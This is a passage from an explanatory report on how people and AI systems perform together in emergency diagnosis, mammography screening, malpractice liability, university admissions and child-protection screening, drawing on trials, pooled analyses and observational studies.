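Brodeur and colleagues also tested a model on real patients, in a study that *Science* published in April 2026. The study's 2024 version covers 79 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. At three points in each patient's care, OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses as a second opinion. Two other physicians scored the lists, usually without being able to tell which came from a person. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

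| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The published figures are similar. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports 67% for the model and 55% for physicians.

Brodeur and colleagues report that o1's lead was most pronounced at triage, when the least information was available. This challenges the idea that people are better than AI when the evidence is thin. But o1 worked from the record, and the physicians were giving second opinions rather than treating the patient. The study therefore compares how well people and AI read sparse notes, and doesn't test how well people judge a patient in front of them. A triage nurse, for example, can see that someone is grey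 and sweating before anybody writes it down.

Even when a model's list of possible diagnoses contains the right one, someone still has to pick it out. In a separate test on 143 difficult published cases, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time but ranked it first only 52% of the time. In roughly a quarter of cases, a skilled reader could have improved on the model's first choice by picking a different diagnosis from its list. The study did not test whether doctors could do this, because it included no doctors working with the newer models.

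Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who found the results impressive but doubted that naming a tricky final diagnosis reflects ordinary practice. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, which they can sometimes do without knowing the exact diagnosis.

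TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how MIRA, an AI agent from Jakob Kather's team at the university, gathered information, ordered tests and prepared treatment decisions in a simulated hospital computer system. In the study, which *Nature* published in June 2026, MIRA's diagnoses were more accurate than those of the physicians in the comparison groups. The data came from more than 500 real emergency cases, but the patients MIRA interviewed were simulated.

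Simulated patients may have made the task easier. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports the researchers' warning that the simulated answers may have been more structured than the speech of real emergency patients. Simulated patients also can't show pain during a physical examination. The underlying records are available to researchers, so the models may have encountered some of them in training. The comparison physicians worked in Germany, where emergency departments operate differently. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*, an expert adds that MIRA matched or exceeded physicians on many of the conditions but not all.

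### What it takes to beat both

Vaccaro and colleagues' two pooled analyses combine such comparisons across many fields. To count as better than the best of either, a team has to meet a strict condition. Let *H* be the average score of people alone, *A* that of the AI alone and *T* that of the team, all measured in the same way in the same experiment. The team shows augmentation if *T* > *H*. It shows synergy, or complementarity, only if

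*T* > max{*H*, *A*}

These are averages over all cases, so the team doesn't have to beat its better member on every case. It gets credit for a case only when its final decision is right, even if one member knew the answer.

When the AI is the stronger member and the score is simple accuracy, the team's result depends on two kinds of change:

*T* = *A* + (AI errors that people correct) − (right AI answers that people spoil)

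To do better than the AI alone, people working with it must correct more of its wrong answers than they change from right to wrong. This becomes harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Share of its right answers that people can spoil before they lower accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
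| 95% | 2.6% |

In the endoscopy study by Roser and colleagues, doctors replaced about three correct AI answers with wrong ones for every AI mistake they corrected. They were therefore less accurate than the AI alone, though more accurate than they had been without it.

This is also the usual pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, which covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, before most research on language models. On average, teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations and worse than the better member by 0.23. The second figure conceals a sharp split:

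- When people alone were better than the AI alone, teams beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people.
- When the AI alone was better, teams did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI, though still 0.74 better than people alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Even if everyone judged equally well, some of the difference in results between strong and weak AIs would remain, because a stronger AI leaves people fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. Training might improve people's judgement, but it can't change how many of the AI's answers are right to begin with. The experiments were also not randomised between strong and weak AIs, so other differences between the tasks may have contributed.

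Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference in this review. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, readers likewise did about as well on the ambiguous statements when the scores were hidden. In more than 95% of the systems in the review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. The pooled averages therefore describe people who review AI output and provide almost no evidence about selective referral.

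Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update on generative AI found the same overall pattern, with better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. The result about dividing the work is exploratory, because those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. Only 54 of the 451 experiments that could test for augmentation could also test for synergy, because researchers seldom measure the AI by itself. The rest may show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI's own results.

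Results in medicine are similar. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, and clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgement first. Judging first keeps the two opinions independent, but people who have committed to a judgement may be slow to change it, as they were in the studies Berger and colleagues analysed. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's output first likewise scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

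A more recent pooled analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that clinicians working with language models did not consistently outperform the models alone.

One exception is a study described in UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*, in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and a language model were more accurate than those of either alone. Groups that paired medical students with one or more models also beat groups of clinicians. These results suggest that people can have useful information even when they fail to improve an AI's answer by reviewing it.

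### Whether supervision lowers accuracy

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues. Drawing on this kind of evidence, they argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argue that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct its errors will probably make the results worse.

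Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out two reasons Emanuel and colleagues give for why physicians could make AI's results worse. One is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, which appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practising. They also point to chess, where AI alone had surpassed even the best human-AI teams by 2017. But a doctor often has information that the AI lacks, whereas a chess player and a computer see the same board.

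Some of their evidence probably exaggerates the AI's lead. In one study they cite, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Nearly all the data come from simulated tasks. But they argue, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), that many studies understate what AI can do because researchers tested older models without adapting them to the task. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. One of the four is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and another has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

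Their conclusion is best supported for the arrangement that most experiments tested, in which a person sees every AI answer and makes the final decision. Even there, the loss varied from 16 points in Goh and colleagues' first trial to an amount too small to detect in the management trial and in Everett and colleagues' redesigned workflow. An average over all cases also can't show whether people should decide the unclear ones. Such cases may be common even in simple medicine. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of virtual urgent care, mostly for respiratory and urinary complaints, in which the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases.

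Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replies to the *JAMA* essay that better performance on a measurable step, such as choosing a test, does not necessarily lead to better care. In a trial in Kenyan clinics, for example, AI improved doctors' written treatment plans but not their patients' outcomes. This is a reason to doubt strong claims for AI alone and equally for doctors with AI.

### Who answers for the decision

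Some defences of human supervision do not depend on accuracy. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians have to stay in the loop because health care is delivered to people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). That is a view about what patients are owed, so a diagnostic trial could not refute it.

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman develop a fuller version of this argument in an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Rodman also co-authored Everett and colleagues' trial and the emergency-room study. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that choosing what to do next is different because it means deciding which risks a particular patient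 should accept. The technically correct treatment may not fit that patient's other illnesses, circumstances or goals, and they think a clinician must answer for departing from it.

This is compatible with much of the *JAMA* argument. A hospital could let an AI make the diagnosis without a doctor correcting it, and still require a doctor to agree on the treatment with the patient and take responsibility for it. The two positions conflict only if taking responsibility includes the power to overrule the AI on questions it answers better than the doctor.

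Parsons and Rodman also claim that clinicians weigh the options differently when they know they will answer for the result. Researchers could test this, but the trials with written cases cannot settle it, because nobody in them had to face a patient afterwards. An AI can take a patient's situation into account if it is given the information. For example, if someone with a lump in the lung says that she dreads surgery, a doctor can enter that in the record for the AI to use. But the AI has no authority to decide how much her dread should count against the risk of cancer. That authority arguably belongs to the patient more than to the doctor or the AI.

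Giving doctors responsibility without real control is also dangerous. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a *BMJ* article, describes a doctor who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to unnecessary treatment. Overriding it means documenting and justifying the choice not to do a biopsy, and the patient could be harmed if the AI is right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the phrase "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who cannot be a reliable failsafe. For Parsons and Rodman, a clinician really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it. A doctor with a few seconds to approve each AI answer would not meet that condition, and would probably catch few of the errors she was answerable for.

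## Trials and observation in working hospitals

In the trials with written cases, nobody's treatment depended on the answer. Breast screening has produced much larger studies in ordinary care. A radiologist looks at a breast X-ray, or mammogram, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Cancers found later reveal some of the wrong decisions.

### An AI score that sets the number of readers

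European guidelines recommend that two people read every screening mammogram, which is difficult where radiologists are scarce. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI score could decide which scans need a second reader. It enrolled about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI was Transpara 1.7.0, a commercial system that looks for signs of cancer on mammograms, and the readers were 16 breast radiologists, nearly all of them experienced. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the route that each scan took:

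1. The hospital's image archive randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists.
2. In the AI group, Transpara gave the scan a score from 1 to 10. The scale should put about a tenth of all scans at each whole number, so the score is a ranking and not a probability of cancer.
3. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region.
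4. The radiologists saw the score from the start. If it was 8 or higher, they read the scan once without the AI's marks on suspicious areas and then again with them.
5. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the flag was an obvious false alarm.
6. Two radiologists could discuss a difficult scan at a consensus meeting before making the final decision.

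The AI's score only determined how much human attention a scan received. This is not selective referral in the strict sense, because the AI never cleared a scan by itself. Lång and colleagues published the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, of whom 306 had no score.

| AI score | Scans | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
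| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists found cancer in only about 7% of the scans with the top score. Missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall, so the threshold for recall is low and the close calls are at the top of the scale. Even in the riskiest group of 490 scans, radiologists recalled only 189 women, of whom 136 had cancer. They decided against recall in the other 301 cases, despite the AI's strongest warning and the instruction to recall. The early analysis had too little follow-up to show how many of those decisions were mistakes.

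In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report the results for all participants. Screening found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, in groups of about 53,000 women each. False alarms did not rise significantly. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the *interval cancers*, those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

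| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the difference in interval cancers was not. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial met its main goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not much worse.

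AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards, with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Chance could explain some of this gap. Otherwise, many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening, and a few might never have done so. Finding a cancer early can still help the woman, but the rise in sensitivity does not mean that the AI prevented one late diagnosis for every extra cancer found.

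MASAI had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. They clearly removed many false alarms, since recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant 2,875 recalls in the early analysis, compared with the actual 861. But a stricter cut-off or a newer AI might remove many of the same false alarms without radiologists. The trial also cannot separate the effect of assigning fewer readers from the effects of the AI's marks or of knowing its score.

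Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected readers to be less likely to recall patients with low scores and more likely to recall those with high scores, which should help if the score is reliable. They saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the rate of false alarms had not changed. But that rate doesn't capture cancers missed because a low score made a radiologist less careful. The later figures on interval cancers are better evidence that such misses were not common enough to outweigh the benefits.

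### When a panel overrules the AI

Other screening programmes have treated the AI as an independent reader and recorded what happened when it disagreed with the radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI flagged the scan, a consensus discussion decided whether to recall the woman. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure used for 15,356 women in Germany between August 2023 and February 2024. The AI was Transpara 1.7.3, and the two readers and a programme director formed the consensus panel.

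The Swedish figures come from Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The German figures are calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| Study and source of the flag | Recalled by the panel | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flagged scans |
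|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: one radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Sweden: AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Sweden: one radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 10 |
| Germany: one or both radiologists, not the AI | 40% | 3% | 1.2 |
| Germany: AI only | 17% | 7% | 1.2 |
| Germany: at least one radiologist and the AI | 76% | 33% | 25 |

In both countries, panels were much less likely to recall a woman based on an AI flag than on a radiologist's, but the recalls based on AI flags found cancer more often. The panels may have required stronger evidence to accept an AI flag. However, a panel that treated both sources equally could produce the same pattern if the AI's flags were mostly either clear cancers or obvious mistakes.

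Most of the flags raised by the AI alone were probably false alarms, since only about one in 100 led to a cancer diagnosis. The German panel accepted nearly four times as large a share of these flags as the Swedish panel, but found hardly any more cancers per flag. This suggests that the Swedish panel missed few detectable cancers by being more cautious, although the AI systems, cut-offs and patients differed. Neither set of figures includes cancers in women the panels did not recall.

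In this comparison, a scan that both a radiologist and the AI flagged was at least ten times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as one that only the AI flagged. A panel that gives little weight to a flag from only one reader, human or AI, is therefore using real evidence.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, came closer to counting the mistakes. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up. One version of the procedure used the decisions of the two original human readers. The other replaced the second reader with a Google AI system, which recommended recall or no recall and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Twenty-two specialists, working in pairs, then handled *arbitration*, in which they jointly confirmed or overruled the first readings.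 One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other also sent cases that both readers had agreed to recall.

| Version of the procedure | Sensitivity before → after arbitration | Specificity before → after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 55.7% → 48.0% | 91.3% → 96.5% |
| One human reader and the AI | 65.4% → 49.2% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

(Sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared during follow-up, including those that only the next screening round found.)

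Based on these percentages, the pairs in the version with the AI correctly dismissed about 3,900 recalls and wrongly dismissed about 117 cancers, so roughly 97% of their decisions against recall were right. These figures include recalls proposed by the human reader as well as by the AI, because the published totals do not separate the two. The AI had correctly recommended recall for 93 of the women whose cancers the pairs dismissed.

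Some of those 93 cases were clearer mistakes than others. Thirteen were cancers that the original screening had found, 28 appeared as interval cancers, and 52 were found only at the next screening. The researchers checked the AI's boxes in the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, and 36 boxes had missed the cancer altogether. In these cases the AI had correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong spot, so a specialist who looked carefully at the marked area had good reason to dismiss it. The AI had marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24 cases.

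Earlier mammograms may have misled the specialists too. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all arbitrated cases in the AI version, and the specialists said these images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the cases that had them. A shadow that looks the same as it did three years ago can seem harmless. Extra information can give a reader a reason to reject a correct warning, although it usually helps, as the patient's history did slightly in the experiment with radiologists and CheXpert.

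After arbitration, the version with the AI performed about as well as the one with two people. It needed half as many initial human readings of the scans that the AI could process, but 53% more arbitrations. Before arbitration, it had caught about a third of the interval and next-round cancers, more than twice the share that two people caught. The specialists who arbitrated dismissed most of these early detections along with the false alarms. Their decisions affected no patients, and several of the researchers worked for Google, so a live test by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

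The AI can also fail to flag a cancer. In the German study, 13 of 115 cancers scored below 10, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The developer says that version of the software uses the same algorithm as MASAI's. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read each of those scans.

### Better diagnoses and the same outcomes

Finding more disease helps patients only if it changes their outcomes. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly. Early treatment may have helped some of those women a great deal and others very little.

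In a 2026 trial in Kenya, AI support improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, according to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by the physician Rajiva Gupta in the Hindustan Times. He points out that a correct diagnosis doesn't make the right treatment affordable or tolerable.

The effect can fade at several stages between a diagnosis and a recovery. To a first approximation,

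fall in failure rate = share of diagnoses corrected × share of those whose treatment changes × fall in the risk of failure when it changes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI corrects 10% of diagnoses. Only half of those corrections change the treatment, because the same antibiotic or advice to rest may suit both the wrong diagnosis and the right one. For those patients, the new treatment lowers the risk of failure by 20 percentage points. The overall failure rate then falls by only 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 percentage point.

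Such a small change is hard to detect. A trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4%. A result that is not statistically significant can therefore mean that the AI made no difference to patients or that it made a difference too small for the trial to detect. The width of the confidence interval matters more than whether the result was statistically significant.

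If a doctor improves on an AI's unclear diagnosis but the patient would have received the same treatment anyway, her better judgement won't affect the outcome. Patients benefit most from a second look when the competing diagnoses call for different treatments.

### What radiologists do with an opaque result

Screening data record whether a panel followed the AI, but not how its members decided. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied that process in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). They observed diagnostic radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital, where AI tools helped detect breast and lung cancer and estimate children's bone age.

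The tools gave definite results without the reasoning behind them. These results often contradicted the radiologists' initial judgements, which left radiologists in all three departments less certain than before. A seemingly clear output became ambiguous when it conflicted with a radiologist's own judgement, because she could not tell whether she or the tool had missed something.

Only the radiologists in the lung-cancer department consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements. They put effort into what the researchers call *AI interrogation practices*, which are ways of working out how the AI's result relates to one's own judgement. For example, a radiologist might re-examine the part of the scan that the software had marked to look for what triggered the mark. She might find a small growth she had missed or a harmless structure the software had marked by mistake, and either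 would give her a reason for her decision.

The radiologists in the breast-cancer and bone-age departments did not do this, and they did not incorporate the AI's results into their final decisions. The researchers call this *unengaged augmentation*, in which an expert and an AI assess the same case but the AI adds little to the expert's judgement. It takes time and money, and it looks like human oversight from the outside.

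The type of task may explain part of the difference. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on a lung scan, but an estimate of bone age is a single number for the whole image, which is harder to question. In the experiments on explanations, too, reasons seemed to help when people could check them against the case. This does not fully explain what happened in the breast-cancer department, though, since software for mammograms can also mark a location.

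Lebovitz and colleagues observed how radiologists worked and did not run an accuracy trial. The lung specialists may have corrected more of their own mistakes, or they may have persuaded themselves to accept some of the AI's mistakes. The departments, all in one hospital, also used different tools for different tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of their practices. For reading ambiguous outputs, the study is mainly useful because it suggests a trial in which one group of doctors is asked to find the cause of each disagreement before deciding.

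### The legal risk of overriding

Doctors who disagree with an AI also have to think about what happens if the AI is right. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this with mock jurors in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the study's two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied whether an AI had been used and, if so, what it had found.

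The table shows how often jurors sided with the patient, using figures from Bettelheim and from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | About 65% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | About 65% |
| The AI also found nothing, and jurors heard how often such results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
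| The AI flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Overruling a correct AI made jurors substantially more likely to find a radiologist liable. If the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, that did not significantly reduce the risk unless jurors also learned the AI's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that this rate was the share of the AI's negative results that were wrong. Hearing it may have reminded jurors that such a problem is easy to miss. Bettelheim reports that error rates could also help a radiologist who dismissed an AI's alarm, because jurors who know that false alarms are common may understand the decision.

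These results give radiologists a reason to order another scan whenever the AI flags something, even if they think the AI is wrong. Bernstein worries about this *defensive medicine*, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. If panels rightly dismiss about 33 recalls for every cancer they wrongly dismiss, as the London study suggests, a doctor who wants to avoid a lawsuit over that one cancer may have to recall 33 healthy women too. Only some missed cancers lead to a claim, but a doctor cannot know in advance which ones will.

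The mock jurors received fewer details than a real jury would, and they judged cases in which the patient had already come to harm and the radiologist was known to be wrong. The study therefore does not measure how often doctors are sued. It also provides little evidence about unclear scores, because the AI either flagged the problem or did not. Jurors might be more forgiving of a doctor who dismissed a warning that the AI had rated as doubtful.

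Some overrides also seem to carry more risk than others. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors about an imaginary patient with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and she came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

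| What the doctor did | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted AI advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected AI advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted AI advice to give an unusual dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected AI advice to give an unusual dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. But a doctor who rejected standard advice departed from normal practice as well as from the AI, so the lower rating may have little to do with the AI. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the groups gave similar ratings to accepting the advice and to rejecting it in order to follow normal practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had found the same pattern among 2,000 US adults.

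This finding can be reconciled with the radiology study. In the chemotherapy case, the doctor chose between two treatments, and established practice gave her a defence. In the radiology cases, there was something on the scan to find, and the AI found it, which suggested that a careful radiologist could have found it too. The German doctors' answers matter in particular because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while lay juries decide such cases in the United States. These doctors generally gave higher ratings than the public did, but they too were harder on the doctor who rejected standard advice.

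Doctors can also face legal trouble for agreeing with the AI. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports a warning from Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, that a doctor who follows a bad recommendation risks becoming the obvious person to sue. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Bettelheim, found that people consistently hold doctors more liable than AI companies, hospitals or regulators, because doctors appear to control how the technology is used.

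Double-checking AI results is a partial remedy. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein and colleagues found it could make jurors less likely to think that a doctor had failed in her duty. But it takes time, and saving radiologists' time was one of the main reasons for MASAI.

The American Medical Association wants to change the law instead. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that in November 2026 the association adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for doctors who decline to follow an AI's recommendation, and vendor liability for harm from defective products. Such a law could reduce unnecessary scans by lowering doctors' legal risk when they have good reason to override the AI. But unless it required doctors to show that they had examined the AI's warning, it would protect a radiologist who never looked at the marked area as well as one who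 studied it and found a good reason to dismiss the warning.

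## Records and field experiments in public decisions

Later diagnoses reveal some of the mistakes made in breast screening, but university admissions have no such check. Lee and colleagues therefore tested only whether an applicant's chance of a place depends on which of the study's two models produced the score the admissions officer happens to see.

### A score that hardly changed admissions

The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in its 2022 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised tests during the pandemic and wanted another signal to help officers decide which files to read first. The researchers had two models, one trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. Because the models were equally good, the researchers could choose at random which score to show with each file without the ethical problem of knowingly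 giving some applicants a worse score. Officers saw only one decile for each file, so the output looked definite.

The two models gave different deciles to 14,305 applicants. Officers admitted about 4.4% of them when shown the higher score and about 4.0% when shown the lower one. Chance could easily explain the difference of 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21), and the effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. Because the university admitted only 5.44% of all applicants, most of the close decisions were probably near the top of the scale. But the higher score gave no clear advantage even among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

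The data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. An effect of that size would still raise a 4% chance of admission to 5%, which is a quarter more offers. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of model did not dominate decisions, but the choice may still have made a difference to some people.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the decisions were correct. An officer who chose applicants at random, or who always favoured the same few schools, would be just as independent of the score. We cannot tell from the experiment whether officers gave the score little weight or relied on it but ignored small differences. Admission rates did rise with the score, but this would have happened even if no officer had looked at it, because both models had learned to predict the university's own decisions.

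### When a fault put the wrong score on the screen

Child protection provides better evidence about whether experts notice a wrong score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses government records to predict whether a child will be reported again or placed outside the home. The output looks definite because it is a number, and a high enough placement score adds the label "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still decide against investigating such a report if a supervisor agrees.

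The live system sometimes misread entries in a family's records as zero and so displayed a wrong score, though usually one close to the correct score. This fault created something like a planted-error experiment, with trained staff and real families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with those the model should have produced, using 11,802 reports up to December 2017.

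| What the worker saw | What the tool should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | No label | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |

Workers were less likely to follow the label when it was wrong, and they often investigated families whose score was too low. Those investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among the families they visited with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

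The workers took some account of the tool. After the county introduced it, the share of reports investigated stayed at about 45% overall but rose from 58% to 71% among families whose correct score carried the "mandatory" label.

These results are more encouraging than those of most planted-error experiments, probably because the workers could open the same records that the tool had misread and had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might check less. The workers were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They clearly resisted scores that were too high only at the top of the scale.

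The correct score is only what the tool would have displayed without the fault, not a ground truth. The study therefore shows that people can catch a calculation error when they have the right data. If the tool had processed every record correctly and still produced an uncertain score, the files might have helped the workers much less.

### A racial gap and what it was compared with

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that Allegheny's workers had narrowed a racial gap from 20 percentage points to 9. The first number is the difference between the shares of Black and white children whom the county would have investigated if it had followed the tool alone. The second is the difference in the decisions that workers made with the tool. The county then sent the researchers better data, and they repeated the analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How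 Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, set out both versions. (The gaps before the tool are calculated here from the published rates.)

| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Racial gap, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, workers with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Racial gap, workers before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
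| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding about the gap still holds after the correction, but the larger gap is hypothetical because the county never let the tool decide alone. In the corrected data, the gap in the workers' own decisions was almost the same before and after the county adopted the tool. The workers kept the tool from widening the gap but did little to reduce the existing one.

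The result of the accuracy comparison reversed, and the researchers no longer claim that either side was more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure here because the tool predicts events such as placement in foster care, which an investigation can help cause. The workers also disagreed with the tool's definition of a correct answer. A smaller gap between groups does not prove that the decisions were better, because that depends on how many children in each group needed help.

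### A trial that followed children to hospital

A later trial in Colorado used an outcome that the child-protection agency did not control. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave teams of social workers access to a similar tool for a randomly chosen group of families. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The researchers then looked for hospital visits that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries or exposure to drugs. Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families.

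The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. Even the top score meant only a 48% probability of removal, and a score of 15 meant 14%. The screen displayed these probabilities, but the workers seem to have discussed only the scores. The designers based the score on the family's past records and not on the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud, so the workers always had information that the tool lacked.

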